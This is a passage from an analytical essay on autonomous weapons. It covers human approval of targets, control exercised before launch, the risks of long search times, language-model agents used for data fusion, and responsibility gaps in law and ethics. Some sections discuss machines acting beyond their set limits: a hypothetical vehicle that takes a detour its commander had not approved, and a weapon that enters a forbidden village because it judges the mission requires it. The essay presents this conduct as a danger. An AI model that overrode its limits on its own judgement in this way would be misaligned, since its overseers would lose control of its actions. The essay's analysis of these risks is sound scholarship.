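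Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 paper for CSIS that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, but only a small minority of drones seem to have had it at the time. Auterion, a large supplier, announced in 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the about 4.5 million small attack drones that the Ukrainian defence ministry planned to buy that year. Other companies also make such kits, and the share has probably risen since. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so jamming doesn't always force an army to give up control. However, the cable limits a drone's range and can snag.

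On 6 July 2026 a small Russian winged drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. According to Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage, operators had directed the drone to that station, and its software picked the final target. Engineers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached a tank.

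The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is fairly good, though much of it comes from a party to the war. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. Other Russian drones of this kind carried such modules but had no antennas for remote control, so nobody could have steered them at the end of their flight. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the module, but this does not show what the software did. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. She did not say that such drones were common, and the reports describe the system as experimental.

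*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) may overstate the drone's autonomy. If the drone could attack only the propane tanks at the chosen station, it might count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, like a missile sent after one formation of vehicles. If it would have dived at any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was autonomous. The published accounts of the wreckage don't establish which was the case.

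On either reading, a person made the most important decision in Zaporizhzhia by sending the drone to the petrol station, which is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. The software then failed to avoid a building. A skilled pilot might have flown around it and hit the tank, possibly killing more people, so human control over the last seconds protects civilians only if the person wants to spare them.

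### Approval and judgement

By all accounts, a person approved the attacks in Gaza, at Barisha and at Minab, but that does not show that the person would have refused a wrong target. At Minab the target was wrong, and nobody refused it. In Gaza, the officers who described Lavender say that a man listed by mistake would usually have passed their check. At Barisha, it is impossible to tell without knowing what the commander saw.

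The obstacles to judgement also differed. Lavender's reviewers could apparently have looked into the intelligence behind a name, but the army did not require them to and they had little time. At Minab the information existed, but in a system that the target database didn't draw on. Another hour of review would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent photograph. A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack would have changed nothing in either case, because both armies already had someone doing that.

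These cases can't show how often human approval is only a formality. They became public because something went wrong or insiders objected, whereas a reviewer's correct refusal of a target goes unreported. An army whose officers rejected a third of the software's suggestions might look much the same from outside as one whose officers rejected none. Representative Ansari (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that the Pentagon report to Congress on its use of AI in the strikes on Iran. Such a report would reveal little about the quality of human review unless it also counted the approved targets that later turned out to be wrong.

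## Can people exercise control before launch instead of at the moment of attack?

The people who plan an attack may have days, photographs and a legal adviser, while an officer who approves a target at the last moment may have 20 seconds and a name on a list. If control means exercising judgement rather than pressing a button, the planners could have more of it than the officer, even when their weapon selects its own target after launch. Armed forces have long relied on judgement during planning, and it plays a larger part in ordinary air strikes than most discussions of human control suggest.

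### A pilot who never sees the target

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Merel Ekelhof, who talked to more than 50 people with experience of targeting, describes a routine mission. An F-16 sets out at night, in cloud and heavy rain, to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm and a recommendation on which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range, a computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

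Ekelhof argues that control over the strike is spread across the people who set the objective, studied the compound, estimated the harm, chose the bombs and gave the order, which she calls distributed control. She thinks one could argue either way about whether this pilot, who has at least read a briefing on a known target, does more than press a button when a computer prompts it. But she considers that the wrong question, and wants diplomats to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

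Suppose the air force replaced the F-16 with an uncrewed aircraft that flew the same route and dropped the same bombs on the same coordinates. Very little judgement would be lost, because the pilot contributed so little. This is a strong argument against the view that human agency ends when no person releases the weapon. But people had studied this particular compound and estimated what bombing it would do. If the aircraft searched for similar compounds instead, nobody would have done that for the one it hit. Ekelhof's example shows that a strike can do without the judgement of the person who releases the weapon, but not that it can do without human judgement about the target.

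Distributed control is also easy to lose, because each participant relies on checks that others are supposed to have made. The F-16 pilot trusts the planners, the aircraft's computer and the bombs' guidance. The officers who set the coordinates for the strike on the school in Minab trusted a database entry that was years out of date, and having many people involved did not prevent the strike.

### Decisions made years before launch

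Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, considers human control at every stage of a weapon's life. During design and development, engineers set the software's operating boundaries. During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use the weapon in a given region. During tactical use, a person may supervise the weapon, but earlier choices affect how well they can do so. For example, an operator told that a target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may react differently from one told that there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians.

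Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. A planner had sent the drone there and authorised strikes in remote areas. Someone, perhaps years earlier, must also have decided that the drone would fire if it got no answer, and that decision mattered more than anything the operator did. An engineer could have made the drone hold fire instead.

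Such choices can go out of date. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that armed forces have good reason to retrain their software on recent data from the front, but that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. Even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. A commander might therefore have good test results for an earlier version of the software than the one the weapon now runs.

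Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) recommends a new legal review whenever the software changes or someone combines existing parts in a new way, for example by having an armed drone take its instructions from a separate computer. The group doesn't think reviews alone are enough. Reviewers compare a weapon with existing law, so they would test for human control only if the law required it.

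### Setting limits and letting go

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood gives one of the fullest defences of unsupervised weapons. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people have to be in the policy loop, but not necessarily in the firing loop.

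Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when tanks are still out but farmers have gone home. She can require every sensor to confirm a target, switch off the vibration sensor where soft ground makes it useless, and program the weapon not to attack anything with certain markings. Each step rules out some possible outcomes. If she can reasonably foresee those that remain, Wood says, the weapon extends her will, even though nobody can stop it after launch.

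An occasional mistake would not show that people lack this control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, despite being unable to predict where every fragment will go and knowing that civilians might be inside. Wood also rejects the tracking condition, under which the weapon itself must respond to moral reasons. An office thermostat has no information about a visitor who will fall ill in a cold room, but its owner still controls the temperature and is to blame for forgetting the visitor.

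Wood is more worried about decision-support systems. Before launching the anti-tank weapon, the commander has to think about targets, bystanders and limits for herself, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation starts with the machine's answer and may defer to it, or "offload" the decision. On this view, people can have better control over a weapon that nobody supervises than over a list of targets that a person approves one by one. That is plausible if the commander is careful and the reviewer is not. But a commander can also copy the limits from last week's mission without thinking, and Wood accepts that better design and training can help reviewers. The experiments on automation bias tested people who received a machine's advice, not officers setting limits in advance, so they don't show which group judges better.

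A bigger problem is that Wood's standard for control is low. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls it and is using it criminally. By the same reasoning, a commander who released the anti-tank weapon over a busy building site would control it too. Only the duties of distinction and precautions would then forbid the attack, and the demand for control would add very little. Wood does exclude one kind of weapon, those that keep learning in the field, because people no longer set the rules those weapons follow.

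### Six minutes and six hours

Missiles that nobody can recall have been common for decades and are the usual precedent for control before launch. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explain how crews keep them to the intended target. Some missiles start searching for a target only after launch, so the pilot fires when the intended target is likely to be the only one in view once the seeker switches on. The first homing torpedo, which Germany used in the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres before it started listening for propellers. Submarine crews fired it only at ships they had already found.

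A crew that launches a loitering munition knows only what kind of target the weapon will attack and roughly where. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air defences. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and covers about 55 miles, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles.

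A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that protected vehicles, such as ambulances, enter the search area at random, on average one every two hours. The rate, written λ, is then 0.5 per hour. If the weapon searches for T hours, the chance that no protected vehicle enters is e^(−λT), so the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The last column of the table adds the assumption that the software mistakes one protected vehicle in 20 for a target, which divides the rate by 20.

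| Search time | At least one protected vehicle enters | Software mistakes at least one for a target |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 2.5% |
| 2.5 hours | 71% | 6% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 14% |

A commander who has just checked the area can expect her information to stay accurate for six minutes. Over six hours it will almost certainly become wrong, and she then depends on the weapon to recognise an ambulance. Good software can offset the added risk of a longer search. A weapon that mistook only one in 60 protected vehicles for a target could search for six hours at the same risk as one that attacked every vehicle and searched for six minutes. This holds only if the error rate from testing also applies to the area being searched and the ambulances used there.

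Limiting the area lowers λ, the arrival rate. Cutting the area to a quarter would reduce the chance of an arrival within six hours from 95 to 53 per cent, if traffic fell in proportion.

The formula shows how quickly a commander's knowledge becomes outdated, but it is too simple to predict deaths. Arrivals are not independent of each other or of the attack, because refugees travel in columns and ambulances drive to the sites of recent explosions. Vehicles may also already be in the area at launch, and a munition that can strike only once is no longer a danger after it strikes.

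A cruise missile's long flight is a poor precedent for a weapon that spends hours searching for a target. The missile can be in the air for several hours, but people have chosen where it will land, and it endangers only those near that place at the moment of impact. A munition that searches for three hours can attack anything that resembles its target at any time during those hours.

Besides limits on area and duration, the ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, and to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Article 36 adds that the limits depend on each other, so a weapon that attacks any large vehicle needs tighter limits on area and search time than one that attacks a single model of tank. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a trend towards weapons that operate over larger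 areas and for longer.

### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Limits restrict what a weapon may do. Commanders also tell their subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how, an approach armies call mission command. It goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. The commander's stated intent includes the operation's purpose, method and desired result. Subordinates then use "disciplined initiative", acting on their own judgement within that intent, for example when the plan fails or the radio is dead. A general who orders a company to hold a bridge doesn't control each shot, but the defence of the bridge is still partly the general's act.

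Adam Hepworth and colleagues want to command machines in the same way. In *Meaningful Human Command* they argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Under their proposal, a human commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out the rest and could divide its task among other machines.

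Hepworth and colleagues test the analogy against each principle of mission command. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk but could only partly share an understanding, follow orders and intent, or show initiative. He judged that they could not take part in mutual trust at all. Hepworth and colleagues change every "partly" to a yes, though they call initiative "functionally bounded". They keep the no for mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it.

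They base these changes on an invented story in which an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour without his answer. He finds out during the journey and approves. The story makes the proposal easy to picture, but it isn't evidence that real machines can do such things, because the vehicle's good choice was written into it.

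In a weapon, the same behaviour would be alarming. Suppose a commander ordered a weapon to stay 500 metres away from a village, and it lost its link while a missile launcher was escaping down the main street. If the weapon crossed the line because the mission seemed to require it, it would break the limit that made her decision to launch acceptable. Soldiers also sometimes break an order to serve its purpose. But their commander has trained with them and has some idea of how they behave under pressure, and they know what a village is and why the order protects it. With a machine, she has test results, which may not include anything like this situation.

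*Meaningful Human Command* concedes that commanders may be unable to predict what the machine will do. Designers would instead shape its choices through constraints and preferences. This may be good enough for an evacuation, but for an attack it removes much of the reason to accept control before launch, which was that the commander could foresee the result.

A machine can follow more of an intent when less of it is left to interpret. "Attack radars that emit this signal, inside this area, until noon" can be programmed directly, but it leaves so little open that it is really a set of limits. "Stop the enemy from shooting at our aircraft" expresses an actual intent. To follow it, someone or something has to decide whether a radar still matters once its crew has begun to pack up. Until recently, only people could interpret an order like that.

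### When software interprets the order

Language models can now do it, if imperfectly, and Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that this is the problem. She writes about agents, programs in which a language model makes a plan, uses tools such as databases and sensors, looks at the results and continues until it reaches its goal. She focuses mainly on their use for data fusion, which means combining reports from drones, radars, satellites, patrols and intercepted calls into a single picture.

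It is unclear how far armed forces already use agents for this. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A few days later, its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

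Suppose a commander says one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. Davidovic names four features that make the agent useful, and she thinks each takes something away from people.

- **Initiative.** The agent can send another drone for a closer look without asking anyone. It also decides when to ask, so people no longer determine when the evidence is good enough.
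- **Interpretation.** It can compare a patrol's notes with radar tracks and notice that three cameras show a patch of blue like the hostage's clothes. Officers may be unable to find out why it trusted one report over another.
- **Goal-orientedness.** It breaks the order into smaller goals and rearranges them when the situation changes. In doing so it restates what the commander wanted, possibly wrongly.
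- **Dynamic memory.** It may recall that shade from trees once changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, and accept a weaker match this time. Two situations that look the same to an officer can then lead to different results, and the officer can't easily tell a mistake from better knowledge.

Governments and scholars disagree about what human judgement in an attack is for, so Davidovic proposes a minimum that she thinks all of them should accept. Her minimum is that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense, to mean the factors people would mention first if asked why the outcome happened. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine which targets are hit. If AI agents do this work, their initiative and interpretation explain the outcome, rather than human judgement. She concludes that such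 agents can't meet the requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the Geneva draft as it stood when she wrote.

One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent, and that diplomats already accept control before deployment. She agrees that people needn't decide at every step. But she argues that once an agent has formed its own sub-goals and changed its plan based on its memory, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains the result well enough.

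Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She replies that an agent makes so many choices so quickly that only another AI system could keep up. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring system worked properly rather than whether a truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether such monitoring could be enough for some purposes.

A military officer who reasons about facts that an agent has selected contributes little to the outcome. Critics may also reply that the officer still makes the final decision to strike, but Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the police officer's selection of the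 evidence explains the mistake.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use these agents for data fusion in lethal operations under foreseeable conditions, but she thinks a ban is unrealistic. She recommends instead that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, and put more effort into testing and technical limits.

### Simpler weapons and human staff

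Davidovic's test would be too broad if it also ruled out old radar-hunting munitions, or officers who rely on their staff. The Harpy, one such munition, has none of her four features in any serious sense. According to the research institute CEPA, the Harpy can't learn or change the rules of its mission. When it destroys a radar, the obvious explanation is that someone sent it to destroy radars.

But the test depends on which question one asks. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* objects that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target. A Harpy may hit one radar and not another three kilometres away because it flew past that one first, in which case nobody's judgement explains the choice. This hardly matters if both radars stood alone in a desert and the commander wanted both destroyed, but if one stood beside a hospital,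 her judgement explains the outcome only if she considered the hospital before launch.

Weapons that recognise vehicles in camera images are harder to classify. A person has chosen tanks as the target, but if the software mistakes a school bus for a tank, no human judgement explains the error. Davidovic nonetheless thinks human involvement can reduce the risk from recognition software on one-way attack drones. That makes sense if someone can look at the image or has kept the drone away from school buses. Without either precaution, such a drone seems to fail her test too, at least when it makes a mistake.

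Human staff also show initiative, interpret reports, reword orders and remember earlier battles. A general may know no more about a target than Davidovic's prosecutor knows about the suspect. Staff work can still pass the test, because the test requires human judgement, which needn't be the general's. In the prosecutor's case, the police officer's judgement explains the wrongful charge, and investigators can question the officer about the missing video. If an AI agent had left the video out, they might find that no person had ever considered whether to include it.

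The comparison with the prosecutor is weaker where the final reviewer can check the facts. If an agent reports a howitzer in a line of trees and an officer sees it in the drone footage, her judgement is a good part of the reason for the strike, and the agent's report is only the reason she looked there first. She might still miss a report of a family in the farmhouse that the agent had discarded as unimportant, so she would need access to the original reports and time to search them. Davidovic's argument is much stronger when the target is a person whom software has identified from hundreds of calls and movements. No single image can confirm the identification, and a reviewer would have to repeat most of the analysis to judge it for herself.

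The argument also applies to the proposal to give machines a commander's intent. An agent needs the features Davidovic lists to follow a broad intent, so what Hepworth and colleagues call delegation is, in her terms, a transfer of judgement to software. Some control would remain if parts of the system were kept out of the language model's reach, as Davidovic suggests. A separate program could switch the weapon off at noon or at the edge of the search area, regardless of the model's output. The evacuation vehicle had no such safeguard, and it went past its limit when the radio failed. This safeguard would keep a weapon out of the village, but it would not help the model tell a bulldozer from a tank in the fields outside.

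## Who is responsible when no human chose the target?

Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should be tried when there is no pilot, and concludes that there may be nobody.

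Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when someone should answer for a harm but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about civilian machines that learn.

### The argument

Together the two papers make the following argument.

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically no one whom it would be fair to hold responsible for the people it wrongly kills.
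2. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
3. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon do not control which targets it attacks.
4. The commander who sends it out does not control this either.
5. The weapon itself cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can punish it.
6. No one else could answer for the deaths.

It follows that fighting with sufficiently autonomous weapons is wrong.

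Matthias argues for premises 2 and 3. A manufacturer normally tells the buyer what a machine will do, and a buyer who follows the manual takes over both control and responsibility. This arrangement no longer works if the machine changes its own rules after the sale. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its settings to the building. The failure was not an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and would have to find new ways of assigning responsibility.

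Sparrow thinks armed forces should do without autonomous weapons. He defends premise 1 by arguing that we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, an idea close to the dignity arguments in the next section. He adds that the families of those killed are entitled to learn who made the decision and why. He accepts that war will always cause some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

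He then rules out the candidates one at a time. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and if it learns, they are no more responsible for what it later does than parents are for children who have left home. The commander's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. An army could lock up or destroy the weapon, but this would be punishment only if the weapon suffered in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of keeping people out of danger.

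Sparrow is writing about future machines that act on beliefs and values of their own. He says that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, whose commanders are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument therefore does not excuse someone who launches a Harpy today. It applies only if weapons become independent enough to make premise 4 true but remain unfit for punishment.

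### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but rejects premise 4, that the commander lacks it. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it would occur whenever she gave a certain order and never when she did not. This resembles the tracking condition, except that the outcome must track her order rather than the moral reasons for and against an attack.

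A commander who orders a weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time controls whether that compound is hit. If she orders it to patrol a region and attack any legitimate targets it finds, she doesn't control which ones it bombs, because it might have found others first. But she does control whether people in the region risk being bombed, since the weapon would drop no bombs without her order. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who operates a machine that picks one of two victims at random. Being unable to choose which one dies doesn't excuse the killer.

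The military commander, unlike the killer, may have meant no harm. Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue commander who knowingly sends rangers into danger to reach an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. "Responsible" here means answerable, and whether someone is also to blame depends on what they knew and how carefully they decided. A military commander could hardly claim not to have known that the weapon might make mistakes.

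This is a good reply for weapons like those in use now, but it makes the commander answerable for taking a risk. Two commanders who send identical weapons on identical missions have taken the same risk, even if only one of the weapons kills a family. The relatives would learn who took the risk, but not that anyone chose these deaths. Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk, when a commander is to blame, and how it matters that many people in an organisation contribute to a decision. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* uses the chain of command to address the last question. Himmelreich's claim covers only commanders who could have decided not to deploy the weapon, so it does not automatically extend to an operator who was told to switch it on.

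Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also reject premise 4. Sparrow had likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom their rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed. They argue that people who hand a weapon to someone not competent to use it are responsible for the result, and that the same goes for a nearly autonomous robot.

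Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, dispute premise 2 instead. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Victims' families would then know who is responsible, and the volunteer could not easily complain of unfairness. But a general who offers to take the blame for something he could not prevent doesn't become guilty of it, and the offer would not be grounds for a court to convict him.

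### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller also deny premise 1. They think it can be right to use a weapon even if nobody is to blame for some of the civilians it kills. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system morally has to be. A company that sells a malaria drug with rare but serious side effects may owe its victims compensation, but is not to blame if the drug is as safe as it has to be.

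Public authorities would set an acceptable error rate for a military robot, engineers would build the robot to meet it, and commanders would keep to the approved uses. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the robots still attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

One objection is that robots protect one country's soldiers by exposing another country's civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller borrow an example to show why shifting risk this way can be wrong. Suppose 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes the risk five times higher for a million people, who have good reason to object even though this policy saves more lives.

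Simpson and Müller answer that robots need not shift risk in this way. They argue that using robots is permissible only if civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technology allows. Both groups then benefit, though soldiers benefit more than civilians.

This comparison has to cover the whole campaign. If robots halved the danger of each strike but led an army to carry out three times as many, civilians would be worse off. A weapon's tolerance level is also harder to verify than a bridge's. A bridge inspector usually works for someone other than the builder, and the public can see if a bridge collapses. A government at war may set the standard, test the weapon, use it and keep the casualty records secret.

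### What a war crime requires

Criminal law has its own responsibility gap, whether or not machines have beliefs or values. A commander's actions may help cause an unlawful attack, but a prosecutor must also show intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains.

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that a war crime must be wilful, which usually means intentional or reckless. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, although it can lead to disciplinary punishment. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This seems stricter than recklessness, since being aware that something *may*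 happen would not be enough.

Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians can therefore be guilty. So can an officer who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a city, at least where recklessness is enough for guilt. Crootof is more concerned with a weapon that did well in tests and is used by a commander for its intended purpose, but still kills everyone in a village. Those killings are not a war crime if nobody acted wilfully.

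Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can also be guilty because of their subordinates' crimes. It applies if a superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits machines badly because a weapon cannot act wilfully, so it cannot commit the crime that the doctrine requires. The commander also cannot punish a weapon, and may be unable to stop an attack that happens faster than people can react.

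It is also unclear when a commander has reason to know that a weapon will break the law. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof argues that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot be enough, because commanders know that soldiers may commit crimes too. A report that one weapon has attacked civilians is more informative, and it is a clearer warning than a report of one soldier's crime would be about his comrades, because copies of the same software tend to share the same faults. A later attack by another copy would still not be a subordinate's crime, but a commander who ignored the report might be directly guilty of recklessness.

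Automation bias can also make it harder to convict an operator who trusts a system's output. If the screen identifies a target as a mortar team and he believes it, he does not know that he is attacking civilians. Whether his trust was reckless depends on what he knew about the system. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reports the legal scholar Marta Bo's objection that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how the same model will work in new circumstances. An operator who understands this and approves targets in unfamiliar terrain without any other check looks more reckless than one whose superiors gave him only the accuracy rate.

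Heller replies that training cannot show how human soldiers will behave in new circumstances either. That is relevant to whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether the operator was reckless.

More human control would not necessarily close the legal gap. Crootof points out that a properly trained operator can make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the resulting attack may still seriously violate the law. It would then be clear who was supposed to be in control, but that person would not be a criminal. Many writers propose extending criminal liability to negligence. Crootof is reluctant, because criminal punishment is meant for people who are morally guilty.

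### Making the state pay

Crootof prefers to hold states liable, which amounts to denying premise 6 (that no one else could answer). Tort law is the part of civil law that requires people to compensate those they injure. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state must pay, even if no individual is guilty. Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, meaning the state pays however careful it was. States decide whether to develop and buy these weapons, so having to pay may deter them from overuse. They also have enough money to compensate the victims.

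Much of the legal basis for holding states responsible already exists, since a state must make full reparation for violations by its armed forces. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, concludes that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issue for state responsibility. Getting states to accept that responsibility is harder. When Iran sued over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. Crootof takes this as a sign that governments resist moral blame more than paying, and that liability without the stigma of a crime might suit them.

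A mistaken attack may be lawful if the people who planned it took all feasible precautions. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) notes that under existing law no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, and therefore proposes an international remedy for civilians. Without a change like this, the families of people killed by a well-tested weapon could have no one to prosecute and no legal violation to sue over.

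Compensation also meets only part of Sparrow's demand. A state can accept responsibility for a death and explain it, but paying a settlement without admitting fault does neither. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* reports that the Geneva experts affirmed accountability as a guiding principle. Reed argues for a mechanism that could assign accountability when no individual can be held responsible, which the principle does not provide.

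### The moral crumple zone

There is also a danger that the wrong person will be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the human operator nearest to an automated system's accident, who may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

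Crootof retells one of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The aircraft was in an aerodynamic stall, having lost the airflow that kept it up, but at its worst the stall was outside the alarm's working range. Each time the pilot did the right thing, the aircraft came back into that range and the alarm sounded. This made the correct action seem like a mistake, and he panicked. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot officer who readied the launchers in 2003 may be a military example.

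A rule requiring human approval could create the same injustice. Imagine an army whose drones search for mortar teams at night and attack them without approval. After a mistaken strike, nobody accepts responsibility, so parliament passes a law requiring a person to approve every attack. The army gives this job to a sergeant, who handles 60 targets a night. For each target, she sees one thermal image labeled "mortar team" and has 12 seconds to decide. She must explain every refusal in writing, but not her approvals.

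One night she approves an attack that kills four farm workers carrying irrigation pipes. A month earlier, the manufacturer warned the colonel in charge that the software sometimes mistook pipes for mortar tubes, but he didn't pass the warning on or give her more time.

Legally, the responsibility gap appears closed, because the log records who approved the strike. The sergeant probably hasn't committed a war crime, since she believed the label, but the army can discipline her for carelessness and end its inquiry there. The families then learn who approved the strike but get no real explanation, because nobody has asked about the warning or the time limit. The sergeant has to answer for a system she had no chance to understand, which is the mismatch the tracing condition is meant to exclude.

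Suppose the software is wrong about one target in 50, and the sergeant notices half of its mistakes. She will approve about four wrong targets a week, and so will any equally good replacement. She could have refused any target, but she had no way of knowing that these were wrong. The colonel could have grounded the drones, slowed the work or told her about the pipes. On Himmelreich's account, the colonel is the one who must answer for the risk.

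The colonel is also in more legal danger than she is. A prosecutor could argue that after the warning he accepted the possibility of civilian deaths, which is recklessness. He might answer that artillery commanders also know some of their shells will kill civilians. The approval rule also lets him argue that he relied on the sergeant to catch the software's mistakes.

If the sergeant had been given ten minutes and clear live video of the farm workers, and had approved the strike without looking, she would deserve much of the blame. A fairer law would therefore require a record of what the operator saw, how long she had to decide and which known faults she had heard about. It would also require the name of the officer responsible for those conditions, so that an inquiry would have to question the colonel as well as the sergeant.

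## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill?

An army could answer many complaints about autonomous weapons by building better ones. If a drone's software mistakes irrigation pipes for mortar tubes, engineers can retrain it to make such mistakes rarer. But some people would object even to a weapon that never attacked a civilian. Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks first whether machines can target people properly and then whether they should. He had called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings.

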